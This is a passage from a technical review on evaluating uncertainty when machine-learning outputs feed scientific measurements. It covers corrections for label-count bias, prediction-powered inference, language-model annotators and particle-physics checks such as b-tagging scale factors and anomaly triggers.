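Scoring methods can also ignore overall brightness by design. *Denoising for high-magnification bioluminescence imaging of cells by machine learning* compares images of human cells carrying a bioluminescent label, which glows without being lit, with fluorescence images of the same cells. The two kinds of image differ in overall brightness, so the researchers rescaled each image to match its reference before scoring it. This is reasonable for judging whether structures are visible, but if a network made everything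 20% too dim, the rescaling would multiply it by 1.25 and the score would not change. *AnF-DiffPET* (2026), which describes a diffusion model for PET, reports the error in mean tracer uptake separately from PSNR and SSIM. This is better practice, although an average over the whole body can still hide an error in one small tumour.

A laboratory can check denoising without a reference. Every pixel was measured, so nothing lies in the null space, and the difference between the raw and restored images should look like noise. In the example, the missing spot would leave a patch in this difference averaging 10 ± 2 units, and the dimmed cell would leave one averaging 2 ± 0.3 units. The laboratory only has to keep the raw images and average the differences over areas as large as the features it wants to measure.

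This does not work for data that the instrument never recorded. *Content-aware frame interpolation (CAFI)* uses networks to add frames between those in a microscope film, and its developers expect it to have trouble with abrupt events, such as a mitochondrion splitting in two. They recommend the method only when faster filming is physically impossible, and only after checking the later analysis against real recordings. A laboratory that tracks mitochondria would film a few samples at full speed, remove every second frame, and compare the tracks from the restored film with those from the original.

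## Labels made by networks and the statistics computed from them

Many scientific results are computed by counting labels, such as the number of dead cells in a dish, the area of forest in a region or the share of galaxies with spiral arms. A network labels each object, and a program adds up the labels. A user may need the uncertainty of a single label or of the total, and the two require different methods.

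### Why the GUM leaves labels out

The GUM's standard deviations describe typical distances from a mean, but labels such as forest and cropland can't be averaged and have no distances between them. In the third edition of the VIM, JCGM calls a property with such values a nominal property and states that "measurement does not apply to nominal properties". It uses the word "examination" instead and accepts that the result of an examination has an uncertainty, but gives no method for evaluating it.

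Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, propose a way to fill this gap. They point out that one document in the GUM suite already deals with labels, because it covers deciding whether a product meets its specification and the probability that it does. But that decision involves comparing a measured quantity with a fixed limit, not applying a trained rule, so the document does not cover uncertainty from training.

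Metrologists also disagree about whether assigning a label is a measurement. Publications from NIST and from New Zealand's standards laboratory count it as one.

### A probability for every class

Bilson and colleagues express the uncertainty of a label by giving a probability for every possible class. Ideally, the probabilities account for the choice of model, its fitted parameters, and errors in the training data and the new input. They should also account for overlap between classes, since two kinds of land can look identical in a satellite image.

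Several formulas condense these probabilities into one number, which is 0 when one class is certain and 1 when all classes are equally likely. For K classes with probabilities p₁ to p_K, three of them are:

- Wilcox's variation ratio, 1 − (K × p_max − 1)/(K − 1), where p_max is the largest probability;
- entropy, −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K), with logarithms to base K;
- the coefficient of nominal variation, which measures how close the probabilities are to being equal.

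| Class probabilities | Variation ratio | Entropy | Coefficient of nominal variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 and five times 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 0.5, 0.46 and four times 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The variation ratio is the same for the last two rows because it uses only the largest probability. The other two measures give a lower uncertainty for the last row because the correct class is almost certainly one of two. They suit a user who wants to rule classes out. But a user who has to choose between the two most likely classes has a harder choice in the last row, where their probabilities are nearly equal, so no single measure suits both users.

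For later calculations, Bilson and colleagues therefore recommend passing on all the probabilities. If a quantity has mean μ_k and standard uncertainty σ_k when the true class is k, its overall mean and variance are

mean = p₁μ₁ + … + p_Kμ_K

variance = (p₁σ₁² + … + p_Kσ_K²) + (p₁(μ₁ − mean)² + … + p_K(μ_K − mean)²)

Suppose a plot of land has an 80% probability of being forest and a 20% probability of being grassland. Forest holds 150 ± 30 tonnes of carbon per hectare in its plants, and grassland holds 10 ± 5 (invented figures). The mean is 122 tonnes per hectare. Uncertainty in the carbon value within each class contributes 725 to the variance, and uncertainty about the class contributes 3,136, so the standard uncertainty is 62 tonnes per hectare. An analyst who accepted the label "forest" would report 150 ± 30 and leave out the larger part of the uncertainty.

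### Land cover in Scotland

Bilson and colleagues tried the framework on satellite images of a 20 km by 20 km area in Scotland. A statistical classifier, simpler than a neural network, labelled each pixel as forest, cropland, grassland or settlement from its brightness in ten colour bands. To represent errors in the input, they corrected the images for haze 25 times with slightly different assumptions. They trained the classifier on a tenth of the labelled pixels from June 2020 and tested it on the rest, then on images from June 2021.

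The share of wrong labels rose from 1.2% in 2020 to 5.7% in 2021. The predicted probabilities worsened even more, from 0.08 to 0.57 on a score where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always predicting the overall class frequencies. A well-calibrated classifier with 5.7% wrong labels could score as badly as 0.57 only if a single class made up about four fifths of the pixels. The classifier was therefore probably far too confident in its mistakes, and the formulas above would carry this overconfidence into any carbon estimate.

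Both error rates are also likely too low for the area as a whole. The reference labels came from earlier maps made by another classifier. The team kept only pixels whose class had not changed in three years and whose confidence score from that classifier was above 95%. These pixels made up 4.7% of the area and were probably the easiest to classify.

### How 10% becomes 13.5%

Suppose a network labels 10,000 cells as diseased or healthy, and 1,000 of them are diseased. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased cells it labels as diseased, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of healthy cells it labels as healthy, is 95%. It therefore labels 900 of the diseased cells and 450 of the 9,000 healthy ones as diseased, which gives a total of 1,350, or 13.5% instead of the true 10%. Although 94.5% of the labels are correct, the count of diseased cells is 35% too high. Labelling a million cells with the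 same proportion diseased would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 13.5%.

If p is the true share, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the reported share is

reported = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction, which statisticians call the Rogan-Gladen estimator after a paper from 1978:

p = (reported + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

Here it gives (0.135 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.10, the true share.

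The correction needs accurate error rates, especially for rare classes. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), the language model GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviews of a paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. If it then called 5% of a large set similar, the corrected share would be about 2%. But the specificity estimate is based on only three errors, and its uncertainty alone gives the corrected share a standard uncertainty of about 2 percentage points, as large as the share itself. The study accounts for this uncertainty by randomly varying both error rates when calculating its intervals. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more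 than 1, because the denominator is then close to zero.

The error rates also depend on whose labels count as correct. For *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a collection of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, the correction reduced the share of promotional posts from 23.9% to 15.0%. The corrected share of educational posts was 12.7% with one annotator as the reference and 24.0% with the other.

### When the error rates change

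The correction assumes that the network makes errors at the same rates in the new population as in the one where those rates were measured. Suppose the microscope's lens gets dirty and the specificity falls from 95% to 90%, while 10% of the cells are still diseased. The network now labels 0.09 + 0.09 = 18% of the cells as diseased, and the old correction turns this into (0.18 − 0.05)/0.85 = 15.3%. A laboratory monitoring the cells over time would report that the diseased fraction had risen by about half, although only the lens had changed.

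Label errors also bias comparisons between groups. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on safety models for drug discovery, shows that when error rates are the same in two groups, the measured difference between them equals the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With our network, true shares of 10% and 20% become 13.5% and 22%, a difference of 8.5 points instead of 10. If the error rates differ between the groups, the measured shares can differ even when the true shares are equal.

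A network's error rates can still be used to correct its counts when the share of positives changes, as long as the objects within each class look the same as before. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, used this to count plankton in images from an underwater instrument. They measured a network's error rates on 421,238 labelled images from 2013 and used them to correct its count for 2014, when the proportion of plankton was different. The corrected interval contained the count from hand labels, but the uncorrected result did not match it. The assumption is plausible for the same instrument a year later, but would be riskier if a new species had arrived, since the network might recognise that species less often.

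### Prediction-powered inference with 500 reference labels

It is safer to check a random sample from the population of interest. The main method in Angelopoulos and colleagues' paper, prediction-powered inference, combines a few reference labels with many machine labels. Let f be the machine label and Y the reference label of an object, each 1 for diseased and 0 for healthy. With N objects that have only machine labels and n that have both, the estimate is

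estimate = mean of f over the N objects − mean of (f − Y) over the n objects

The first term is the machine's count and the second is its average error, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier. The two terms come from separate samples, so their variances add:

variance = Var(f)/N + Var(f − Y)/n

The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance.

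Suppose the network labels 100,000 cells and calls 13.5% of them diseased. An expert examines another 500, chosen at random, and finds 50 diseased. The network missed 5 of these and wrongly flagged 23 healthy cells. Its average error is (23 − 5)/500 = 3.6%, so the corrected estimate is 13.5% − 3.6% = 9.9%. The variance of the errors is 28/500 − 0.036² = 0.0547, and that of the network's labels is 0.135 × 0.865 = 0.117. The variance of the estimate is therefore 0.117/100,000 + 0.0547/500 = 0.00011, which gives an interval of ± 2.1 percentage points.

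| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 machine labels alone | 13.5% | ± 0.2 points |
| 500 reference labels alone | 10.0% | ± 2.6 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 9.9% | ± 2.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 9.9% | ± 2.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned (see below) | 9.9% | ± 1.8 points |

The interval from the machine labels alone is by far the narrowest and the only one that doesn't contain the true share. Prediction-powered inference gives an interval about a fifth narrower than the one from the reference labels alone, as if the expert had examined 810 cells instead of 500. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 reference labels, so labelling more cells by machine would hardly reduce it. The same limit applies to averages of readings that share a model error, but here the laboratory has measured the shared error and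 knows how uncertain it is.

The savings can be larger with a more accurate network. To show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 images labelled by people, compared with 449 without the machine labels. For a question about protein structure, they needed 316 reference labels instead of 799.

### Why the reference set has to be random

The formula subtracts the average error in the reference set from the count for the whole population. This is valid because the reference set is a random sample, so its average error equals the population's apart from chance differences, which the variance accounts for. The formula works for any network, however biased, even if nobody knows why the network makes mistakes.

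Suppose the expert examines only sharp images because they are easier to judge. If the network's specificity on these images is 99%, it misses about 5 diseased cells and wrongly flags 4 or 5 healthy ones. These errors nearly cancel, so the estimate stays at about 13.6%, with an interval of about ± 1.2 points. This estimate is wrong, but its interval is narrower than the one from a random sample.

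Objects can have different chances of selection for the sample, as long as every chance is known and greater than zero. For example, a laboratory can select blurred images at ten times the rate of sharp ones if it weights each reference label in inverse proportion to the object's probability of selection. As with any test set, the laboratory must not use the reference labels to train the network.

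Survey statisticians have used such methods for decades. Angelopoulos and colleagues identify their formula for means as the "difference estimator" from survey statistics. They extend the approach to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, and to predictions from any machine-learning system.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that a laboratory can reuse the error rates in the Rogan-Gladen correction for another population if it believes they stay the same, whereas prediction-powered inference needs new reference labels from each population. This requires more labelling but avoids the assumption of constant error rates, which failed when the lens got dirty.

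### What has been added since 2023

The original method can give a wider interval than the reference labels alone. If only 1% of cells are diseased and the network's error rates are unchanged, false alarms outnumber diseased cells by about five to one. The variance of f − Y is then 0.048, compared with 0.0099 for Y alone, and the interval is 2.2 times as wide.

*PPI++* (2023) removes this problem by multiplying every machine label in the formula by a weight λ. The estimate remains unbiased for any fixed λ (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026). Setting λ = 0 uses only the reference labels, and λ = 1 gives the original method. When machine labels are plentiful, the best λ is the covariance of the machine labels f and the reference labels Y, divided by the variance of f. The variance of the estimate is then (1 − r²) times the variance from reference labels alone, where r is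 the correlation between machine and reference labels.

For the 500 cells, the best λ is about 0.65 and r² is 0.55, so the tuned method is as precise as using about 1,100 reference labels alone. When only 1% of cells are diseased, r² is 0.13 and the network saves little labeling.

Other additions deal with the reference set. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) is for laboratories that have no trained network and must use the same labels both to train one and to correct it. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents a software library of ten estimators, including some for small samples and some for clustered samples, such as many cells from each patient.

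Reference labels can be wrong too. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) considers projects in which ordinary annotators label a random sample and an expert reviews a random part of it. The method assumes that the expert is right. It uses the expert's labels to correct the annotators' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the machine's. In simulations, it reduced the error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert's labels, provided the annotators' labels contained useful information.

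### Language models as annotators

Social scientists increasingly use large language models to label texts, for example to classify sentences from party manifestos as left-wing or right-wing. A researcher only has to write an instruction, called a prompt, and can create a slightly different classifier by rewording it.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how often this leads to wrong conclusions. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets and had 18 language models produce 13 million labels, using at least five prompts for each task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they compared the result from a model's labels with that from human labels.

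| Labels from | False differences | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, the best model | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, the worst | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The first column of percentages covers hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two cover those where they did. The overall risk weights both groups equally. Even when GPT-4o correctly found a difference, the estimated size was wrong by 41% on average.

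In one task, a model scored 96% on a standard accuracy measure but led to wrong conclusions for 16% of the hypotheses. Wrong conclusions were most common when the result was close to the threshold for statistical significance.

Baumann and colleagues use the term "LLM hacking" for wrong conclusions caused by the choice of model or prompt, whether by accident or on purpose. A dishonest researcher who tried every combination of model and prompt in their study could have found a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. They recommend that researchers choose the model and prompt in advance and report every combination they try.

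The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably make fewer errors. But choosing among many classifiers remains a problem as long as they disagree on some texts.

### Which corrections helped

Baumann and colleagues also tested 21 ways of using between 25 and 1,000 human labels. Replacing some machine labels with human ones left the rate of false differences at 30% to 38%. Analysing 100 human labels alone reduced it to about 10%. Confidence-driven inference, which is related to the tuned method above, reduced it to the intended 5% with 100 human labels. Design-based supervised learning, the method that Chew and Williams extended, also reduced it considerably.

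However, the corrected methods missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than the uncorrected mixture did. Overall, 1,000 human labels alone worked best, with a risk of about 20%.

Many of these misses were unavoidable because the benchmark used up to 10,000 human labels. If the true shares in two equal groups are 30% and 40%, a test with 10,000 labels almost always detects the difference, but a test with 100 misses it about four times out of five. The uncorrected mixture treats every machine label as correct, so it misses fewer differences but also finds many false ones.

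In a blog post, *Language Model Hacking*, Dallas Card finds the main result convincing but questions how the study measured errors. The study treats the human labels as correct, although a good model may be more reliable than some of the annotators. About half of the hypotheses came from automatic splits of the texts, for example by whether they contain a certain word, and few researchers would test these. Card also doubts that many differences between social groups are exactly zero, so some differences counted as false may be real but undetectable with so few human labels. Card would have liked the study to make more use of random splits of the texts, for which the true difference is zero.

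Card was most surprised that design-based supervised learning did slightly worse than human labels alone, since in theory it should usually do better. Card suspects that a few unusual cases distorted the average. Card also discusses a study by Yang and colleagues, which found that most analyses needed 800 to 1,000 human labels before the method helped.

Rare classes may explain part of this. Baumann and colleagues divided tasks with up to 48 classes into yes-or-no questions, so the answer to many questions must have been "yes" for only a few texts. As with the 1% of diseased cells, machine labels then add little information even if most are correct. The method also fits a model to the human labels, which adds noise when there are few of them. A researcher can estimate the benefit of machine labels in advance by labelling a small random sample and calculating r². If it is 0.13, as for the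 rare cells, machine labels can replace at most about 13% of the human ones.

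## How particle physics and gravitational-wave astronomy check networks in use

Experts can check some of the labels a network gives to cells, but they can't check its labels for jets, the sprays of particles that fly out of a proton collision, because nobody can tell for certain what produced a particular jet. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) have therefore found other ways to measure how often their networks are right. Gravitational-wave astronomers have an easier task, because they can calculate how well each of a network's answers fits the data.

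### A network that recognises b-jets

A jet starts from a quark or a gluon. Many analyses depend on identifying the jets that started from a bottom quark, called "b-jets", such as studies of Higgs bosons, which often decay into bottom quarks. Particles that contain a bottom quark live for about 1.5 picoseconds, long enough to travel a few millimetres or more before they decay, so some of the tracks in b-jets begin away from the collision point.

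In *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* (2025), the ATLAS Collaboration describes GN2, a network that looks for such patterns in up to 40 tracks per jet. It outputs the probabilities that the jet is a b-jet (p_b), a c-jet from a charm quark (p_c), a jet from a tau particle (p_τ) or a "light" jet from anything else (p_u). ATLAS combines the four into one score:

D = ln(p_b / (0.2 p_c + 0.01 p_τ + 0.79 p_u))

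A jet with probabilities of 0.90, 0.08, 0.01 and 0.01 scores 3.6. ATLAS sets thresholds on this score so that a chosen share, such as 70%, of the b-jets in simulated collisions pass.

ATLAS trained GN2 on about 260 million simulated jets, since only a simulation supplies the true origin of every jet. It trained four copies, leaving out a different quarter of the simulated jets each time. When an analysis uses a simulated jet, the copy that was not trained on that jet assigns the label.

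Simulated jets differ from real ones because simulation programs approximate both the physics and the detector. ATLAS tested GN2 on jets from two other simulation programs. Its efficiency, the share of b-jets it accepts, changed by less than 2%, but the share of c-jets it accepted by mistake changed by up to 10%. This test measures how much the programs differ from one another, but real collisions could differ from all of them. ATLAS considers it impractical to correct every input to the network, so it measures the efficiency directly in real data.

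### Control samples and scale factors

To measure the efficiency, physicists need real jets that they know to be b-jets without using the network. They get these from top quarks, nearly all of which decay into a bottom quark and a W boson. For *Measurement of the b-jet identification efficiency in dileptonic tt̄ events* (2026), ATLAS selected collisions from 2022 and 2023 with exactly two jets, one electron and one muon of opposite charge. This combination is typical of a pair of top quarks. Physicists call such a selection a control sample, meaning that they know its composition from other evidence.

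Even in the purest part of the sample, both jets are b-jets in only about 58% of the collisions. ATLAS estimates the composition from the combined mass of each jet and its lepton (the electron or muon). If a jet and lepton come from the same top quark, this mass rarely exceeds about 150 GeV, so collisions with larger masses contain more jets of other kinds. A single fit to 390 counts determines 40 corrections to the composition and 20 efficiencies.

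The scale factor is the efficiency in real data divided by the efficiency in simulation. A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how it works:

1. A control sample contains 10,000 jets, and the fit attributes 8,000 of them to bottom quarks.
2. The network accepts 5,060 of the 10,000.
3. From another control sample, physicists know that 1.4% of the other 2,000 jets pass by mistake, which makes 28.
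4. The network therefore accepted 5,032 of the 8,000 b-jets, or 62.9%.
5. In simulation it accepts 65%, so the scale factor is 0.629/0.65 = 0.968.

Analysts correct the simulation and leave the network and the real data unchanged. A simulated collision with one accepted b-jet counts as 0.968 of a collision, and one with two counts as 0.968² = 0.937. A b-jet the network rejected gets a weight of (1 − 0.629)/(1 − 0.65) = 1.06, which keeps the total number of jets the same.

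The measured efficiency and scale factor depend on how many of the jets are b-jets. If only 7,900 were, the efficiency would be 63.7% and the scale factor would rise by 1.2%, which is more than the total uncertainty ATLAS reports for its best-measured jets.

The published scale factors range from 0.9 to 1.3. The table shows their uncertainty for jets with 60 to 140 GeV of momentum perpendicular to the beam. The first column of figures is for the highest scores, which 65% of simulated b-jets reach, and the second is for the lowest scores, which contain the last 10% of those jets.

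| Source of uncertainty | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| Simulation of top-quark pairs | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Simulation of single top quarks | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| Electrons from other sources | less than 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Other jets accepted by mistake | less than 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Limited number of simulated collisions | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Limited number of real collisions | 0.4% | 3.0% |
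| Total | 0.9% | 7.8% |

This is effectively an uncertainty budget for a neural network. Measuring the efficiency in real data has reduced the dependence on simulation, but the largest uncertainties still come from it. For jets with a momentum of 20 to 40 GeV, the total uncertainty reaches 25% at the lowest scores.

ATLAS uses other control samples to measure the network's mistakes. It takes light jets from collisions that also produce a Z boson, and c-jets from W bosons in top-quark decays. In most ranges of the score, light jets turn up 1.3 to 1.5 times as often in real data as in simulation. Relying on simulation alone would therefore underestimate the number of light jets mistaken for b-jets by about a quarter to a third.

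The control sample covers momenta from 20 to 400 GeV, whereas the training jets go up to 6,000 GeV. This measurement provides no scale factors above 400 GeV, so physicists have to extrapolate. Each new network also needs its own scale factors. Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, reports that GN2's successor, GN3, rejects c-jets about 1.8 times as well as GN2 and light jets about 2.3 times as well. Those figures come from simulated collisions, so the gain in real data is uncertain until ATLAS repeats the measurement.

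### Nuisance parameters

The uncertainty of a scale factor enters the final analysis as a nuisance parameter, a quantity that the physicists do not want to know but have to include in the fit. Let α be the number of standard uncertainties by which the scale factor is wrong. Suppose a simulation with corrected weights predicts 937 collisions with two accepted b-jets, all of them from the process of interest. If each jet's scale factor has an uncertainty of 0.9% and both jets share the same error, the prediction has an uncertainty of 1.8%. The fit looks for the values of μ and α that maximise

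L(μ, α) = Poisson(N | 937 μ (1 + 0.018 α)) × exp(−α²/2)

where N is the observed number of collisions and μ is the signal strength, the true rate divided by the predicted one. The last factor penalises values of α that disagree with the control sample.

If N is 960, the best fit is μ = 1.025 and α = 0. Counting 960 collisions gives a statistical uncertainty of 3.2%, and the scale factor contributes 1.8%, for a total of 3.7% when added in quadrature. More collisions would reduce only the statistical part, because the scale factor's error, like any shared model error, does not average out. The fit accounts for this by using the same α for every collision.

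A real fit combines many counts, and some of them may determine α more precisely than the control sample did. *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* (2024) treats this as a warning sign that the description of the uncertainty may be too simple, in which case the result would depend on details that nobody knows well.

### Ghosh and Nachman's warning

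Some physicists have proposed training networks so that their output does not depend on an uncertain quantity, in which case that quantity's nuisance parameter would have no effect. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict from the first network's output which version of the simulation a jet came from. The first network learns to classify jets while making its output reveal as little as possible about the simulation version.

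Ghosh and Nachman (2021), in *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties*, tested adversarial training on a network that recognises jets from W bosons. No exact theory describes how quarks turn into the particles of a jet, so physicists often run two programs, Pythia and Herwig, which use different models, and take the difference between their results as the uncertainty. With ordinary training, the network's ability to reject other jets differed by about 40% between the two programs. Adversarial training reduced the difference to about 20%.

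Ghosh and Nachman had kept a third program, Sherpa, out of the training, and the difference between Sherpa and Pythia was nearly the same before and after it. A physicist with only Pythia and Herwig would have reported half the uncertainty, although the network was no less sensitive to the choice of model. The network was also worse at recognising W bosons.

Their second example involves a calculation done as a series of ever smaller terms. Physicists usually estimate the effect of the terms they leave out by varying an arbitrary scale in the calculation by a factor of two. Ghosh and Nachman deliberately stopped after the first term, trained a network to ignore the scale, and compared the result with a calculation that included the next term. The apparent uncertainty fell by at least half, but the difference from the better calculation stayed the same or grew.

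A laboratory could make the same mistake with its lighting. Suppose an engineer compares two lamps to estimate how much lighting affects a pore's measured diameter, then trains the network to give the same diameter under both. The comparison now shows no effect, but a third lamp may shift the result as much as before. The two lamps were the engineer's only sample of possible lighting conditions, and after training, comparing them no longer indicates how much other lighting would change the result.

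Training a network to remove its dependence on an uncertainty is sound when the uncertainty consists of known components with a clear statistical meaning. Theory uncertainties rarely do, and if Sherpa were added to the training, the same problem would remain with a fourth program. Ghosh and Nachman therefore advise against removing the dependence on theory uncertainties until physicists know the complete set of theory nuisance parameters. *Beyond Scale Variations* (2024) works towards such a set by identifying independent sources of theory uncertainty and giving each its own parameter.

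### A likelihood made of networks

When a network only sorts collisions into histogram bins, poor training makes the measurement less precise but does not bias it, because physicists run the same network on simulated collisions and its mistakes affect the prediction and the data alike. In neural simulation-based inference, which learns from simulated pairs of parameters and data, the network's output goes straight into the likelihood. *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* points out that errors in that output can bias the result or make the intervals wrong.

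ATLAS used the method in *Measurement of off-shell Higgs boson production in the H*→ZZ→4ℓ decay channel* (2024). Most Higgs bosons have a mass very close to 125 GeV, but a few "off-shell" ones appear at much higher masses. Comparing the rates at which the two kinds are produced gives the width of the Higgs boson, which indicates how quickly it decays. Theory predicts a width of 4.1 MeV, hundreds of times too small for the detector to resolve directly.

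The measurement is hard because the signal interferes with the background, much as two waves can partly cancel. For one way of producing the Higgs boson, the probability density of a collision with measured properties x is

p(x|μ) = (μ ν_S p_S(x) + √μ ν_I p_I(x) + ν_B p_B(x)) / ν(μ)

S, I and B stand for signal, interference and background. Each ν is an expected number of collisions, and each p is a density. Because of the square root, no single histogram is best for all values of μ. ATLAS describes each collision by 14 properties and trains networks to estimate how each density compares with a fixed reference.

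In a simpler case without interference, suppose we expect 10 signal and 90 background collisions, and the network estimates that one collision is four times as likely under signal as under background. That collision is then (10 × 4 + 90)/100 = 1.3 times as likely if the signal exists as if it does not. The fit multiplies these factors for all collisions. If the network's ratio were 10% too high, at 4.4, the factor would be 1.34. Over 100 such collisions, this error would inflate the evidence for a signal about 20 times.

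ATLAS therefore trained between 100 and 700 networks for each process and averaged groups of them. It then ran several checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compare the networks' density ratios with ratios counted in simulated collisions | Excellent agreement |
| Use the ratios to turn simulated collisions with μ = 1 into ones with μ = 0.3 or 1.7, and compare them with direct simulations | Agreement, in many different properties |
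| Train another network to tell the converted collisions from directly simulated ones | It could not |
| Run the whole fit on simulated data with known values of μ | Correct values, within the statistical uncertainty |
| Replace the simulation of the main background with one from another program | Still the correct values |

The fit has 127 nuisance parameters. To find intervals with the right coverage, ATLAS generated many artificial experiments for each value of μ and recorded how much the test statistic varied, a procedure called the Neyman construction. The artificial experiments also rely on density ratios from networks, so an error in those ratios could show up in the comparisons with direct simulations but not in this step.

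The earlier analysis of the same collisions had used histograms:

| | Histograms | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected significance | 0.5σ | 1.3σ |
| Observed significance | 0.8σ | 2.5σ |
| Signal strength | 0.79 (+1.21, −0.77) | 0.87 (+0.75, −0.54) |

The significance is the distance, in standard deviations, from what we would expect without off-shell Higgs bosons. The expected values are the fairer comparison because the observed 2.5σ includes some luck. If the standard theory is right, about 11% of experiments would produce data at least this favourable. The change of analysis method raised the expected value from 0.5σ to 1.3σ. Doing this with histograms would have taken six or seven times as many collisions, because significance grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data.

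Nearly all the checks used simulated collisions, so they show that the networks learned the simulation correctly. ATLAS also compared the distributions of the network outputs on real data with the prediction, and found that the fit did not pull any nuisance parameter far from its expected value. A flaw in the simulation that none of the 127 nuisance parameters describes could still bias the result, as it could in an analysis that uses histograms.

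### Networks that decide what to keep

Bunches of protons cross inside the LHC's detectors 40 million times a second, far more often than the ATLAS and CMS experiments can record. In ATLAS, the first stage of the trigger keeps about 100,000 crossings a second, and the second stage records about 3,000 of these, or about one in 13,000 of all crossings. According to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025), the first stage in CMS has only 3.8 microseconds for each decision.

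Most triggers select collisions that contain something specific, such as an energetic muon. *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (CMS Collaboration, 2026) describes AXOL1TL and CICADA, the first networks at the LHC to select collisions merely because they are unusual. Both are based on autoencoders, networks that compress their input to a few numbers and then try to rebuild it. They learn from ordinary collisions, so they rebuild unusual ones less accurately. AXOL1TL uses the particles and jets that the trigger has found, whereas CICADA uses a coarse map of energy deposits.

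Vami (2026) reports in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* that the two networks selected more than four billion collisions in 2024. Collisions that no other trigger would have kept made up less than 1% of the first stage's output. ATLAS has started more cautiously with its own anomaly trigger, GELATO. According to Giacalone, GELATO currently selects one collision a second at the first stage and one every ten seconds at the second, and the targets are 500 and 10 a second.

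CMS could test its networks before letting them decide which data to record. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (2024) describes tests in a copy of the trigger that receives the same inputs but does not affect which data CMS records. A laboratory that wants a network to choose X-ray projections could similarly take all the projections for a while and note which ones the network would have skipped.

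One way physicists can partly check a network that is already selecting collisions is to look for known particles in the data it keeps. In the collisions that AXOL1TL selected, pairs of muons show clear peaks at the masses of the Z boson and the J/ψ. These peaks confirm that the network selects real physics and not just detector noise, but they do not show how many interesting collisions it discards.

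The ALICE experiment came closer to this when it tested a network that discards up to 18% of the signal clusters in its main tracking detector because they probably belong to no useful track. According to Giacalone, the mass peaks of three known particles were the same with and without the discarded clusters. This is good evidence that discarding them does not harm measurements of those three particles and others that leave similar tracks.

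To measure how often a trigger misses something, physicists need collisions that they recorded for another reason. A Z boson often decays into two muons. If the first muon was enough for the trigger to keep the collision, the second is a fair test of whether the trigger identifies muons. If the trigger also identified the second muon in 9,000 of 10,000 such collisions, its efficiency is 90.0 ± 0.3%. ATLAS uses this method, called tag-and-probe, for its electron and muon triggers. Physicists can test an anomaly trigger similarly by counting how many collisions kept by other triggers it would also have selected. But this test can't measure its efficiency for a kind of collision that every other trigger misses.

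Random samples have no such blind spot. CMS records some crossings without looking at their content, which it calls zero-bias data, and trains its anomaly networks on them. Suppose an experiment records 100 random crossings a second for 10 million seconds, roughly a year's running. It then has a billion of the 400 trillion crossings. How useful they are depends on how common the process is:

| Process happens once in | Total in the year | Expected in the random sample |
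|---|---|---|
| 1 million crossings | 400 million | 1,000 |
| 1 billion crossings | 400,000 | 1 |
| 1 trillion crossings | 400 | 0.001 |

Physicists can measure a trigger efficiency near 50% to within 1.6 percentage points from 1,000 examples, but they can measure almost nothing from one. If the random sample contains no collisions of some new kind, the 3/n rule for passed tests limits their rate to three in a billion, which still allows 1.2 million of them in the year.

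A prescaled trigger applies a loose selection and keeps, say, one in every 1,000 collisions that pass. Each recorded collision then represents 1,000, so 25 recorded collisions imply that 25,000 ± 5,000 passed. This works well for collisions that narrowly miss the main trigger's threshold, but it cannot recover any particular collision that the experiment discarded.

The efficiency of an anomaly trigger depends on how the particle behaves, so it has no single value for an unknown particle. Physicists can calculate it for any particle they can simulate, and Giacalone reports that the latest version of AXOL1TL is more efficient than the previous one for most of the test signals at the same total rate. But if the trigger finds nothing, physicists can rule out only the particles they have simulated.

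A stronger test is possible once the data are on disk. CMS applied a related method to recorded jets to test whether a network trained without labels would rediscover the top quark. Vami reports that it did, with a naive significance above 10σ. The most unusual jets had a mass of about 173 GeV, contained a bottom quark and had three prongs, as expected for jets from top quarks.

### How DINGO checks each proposal

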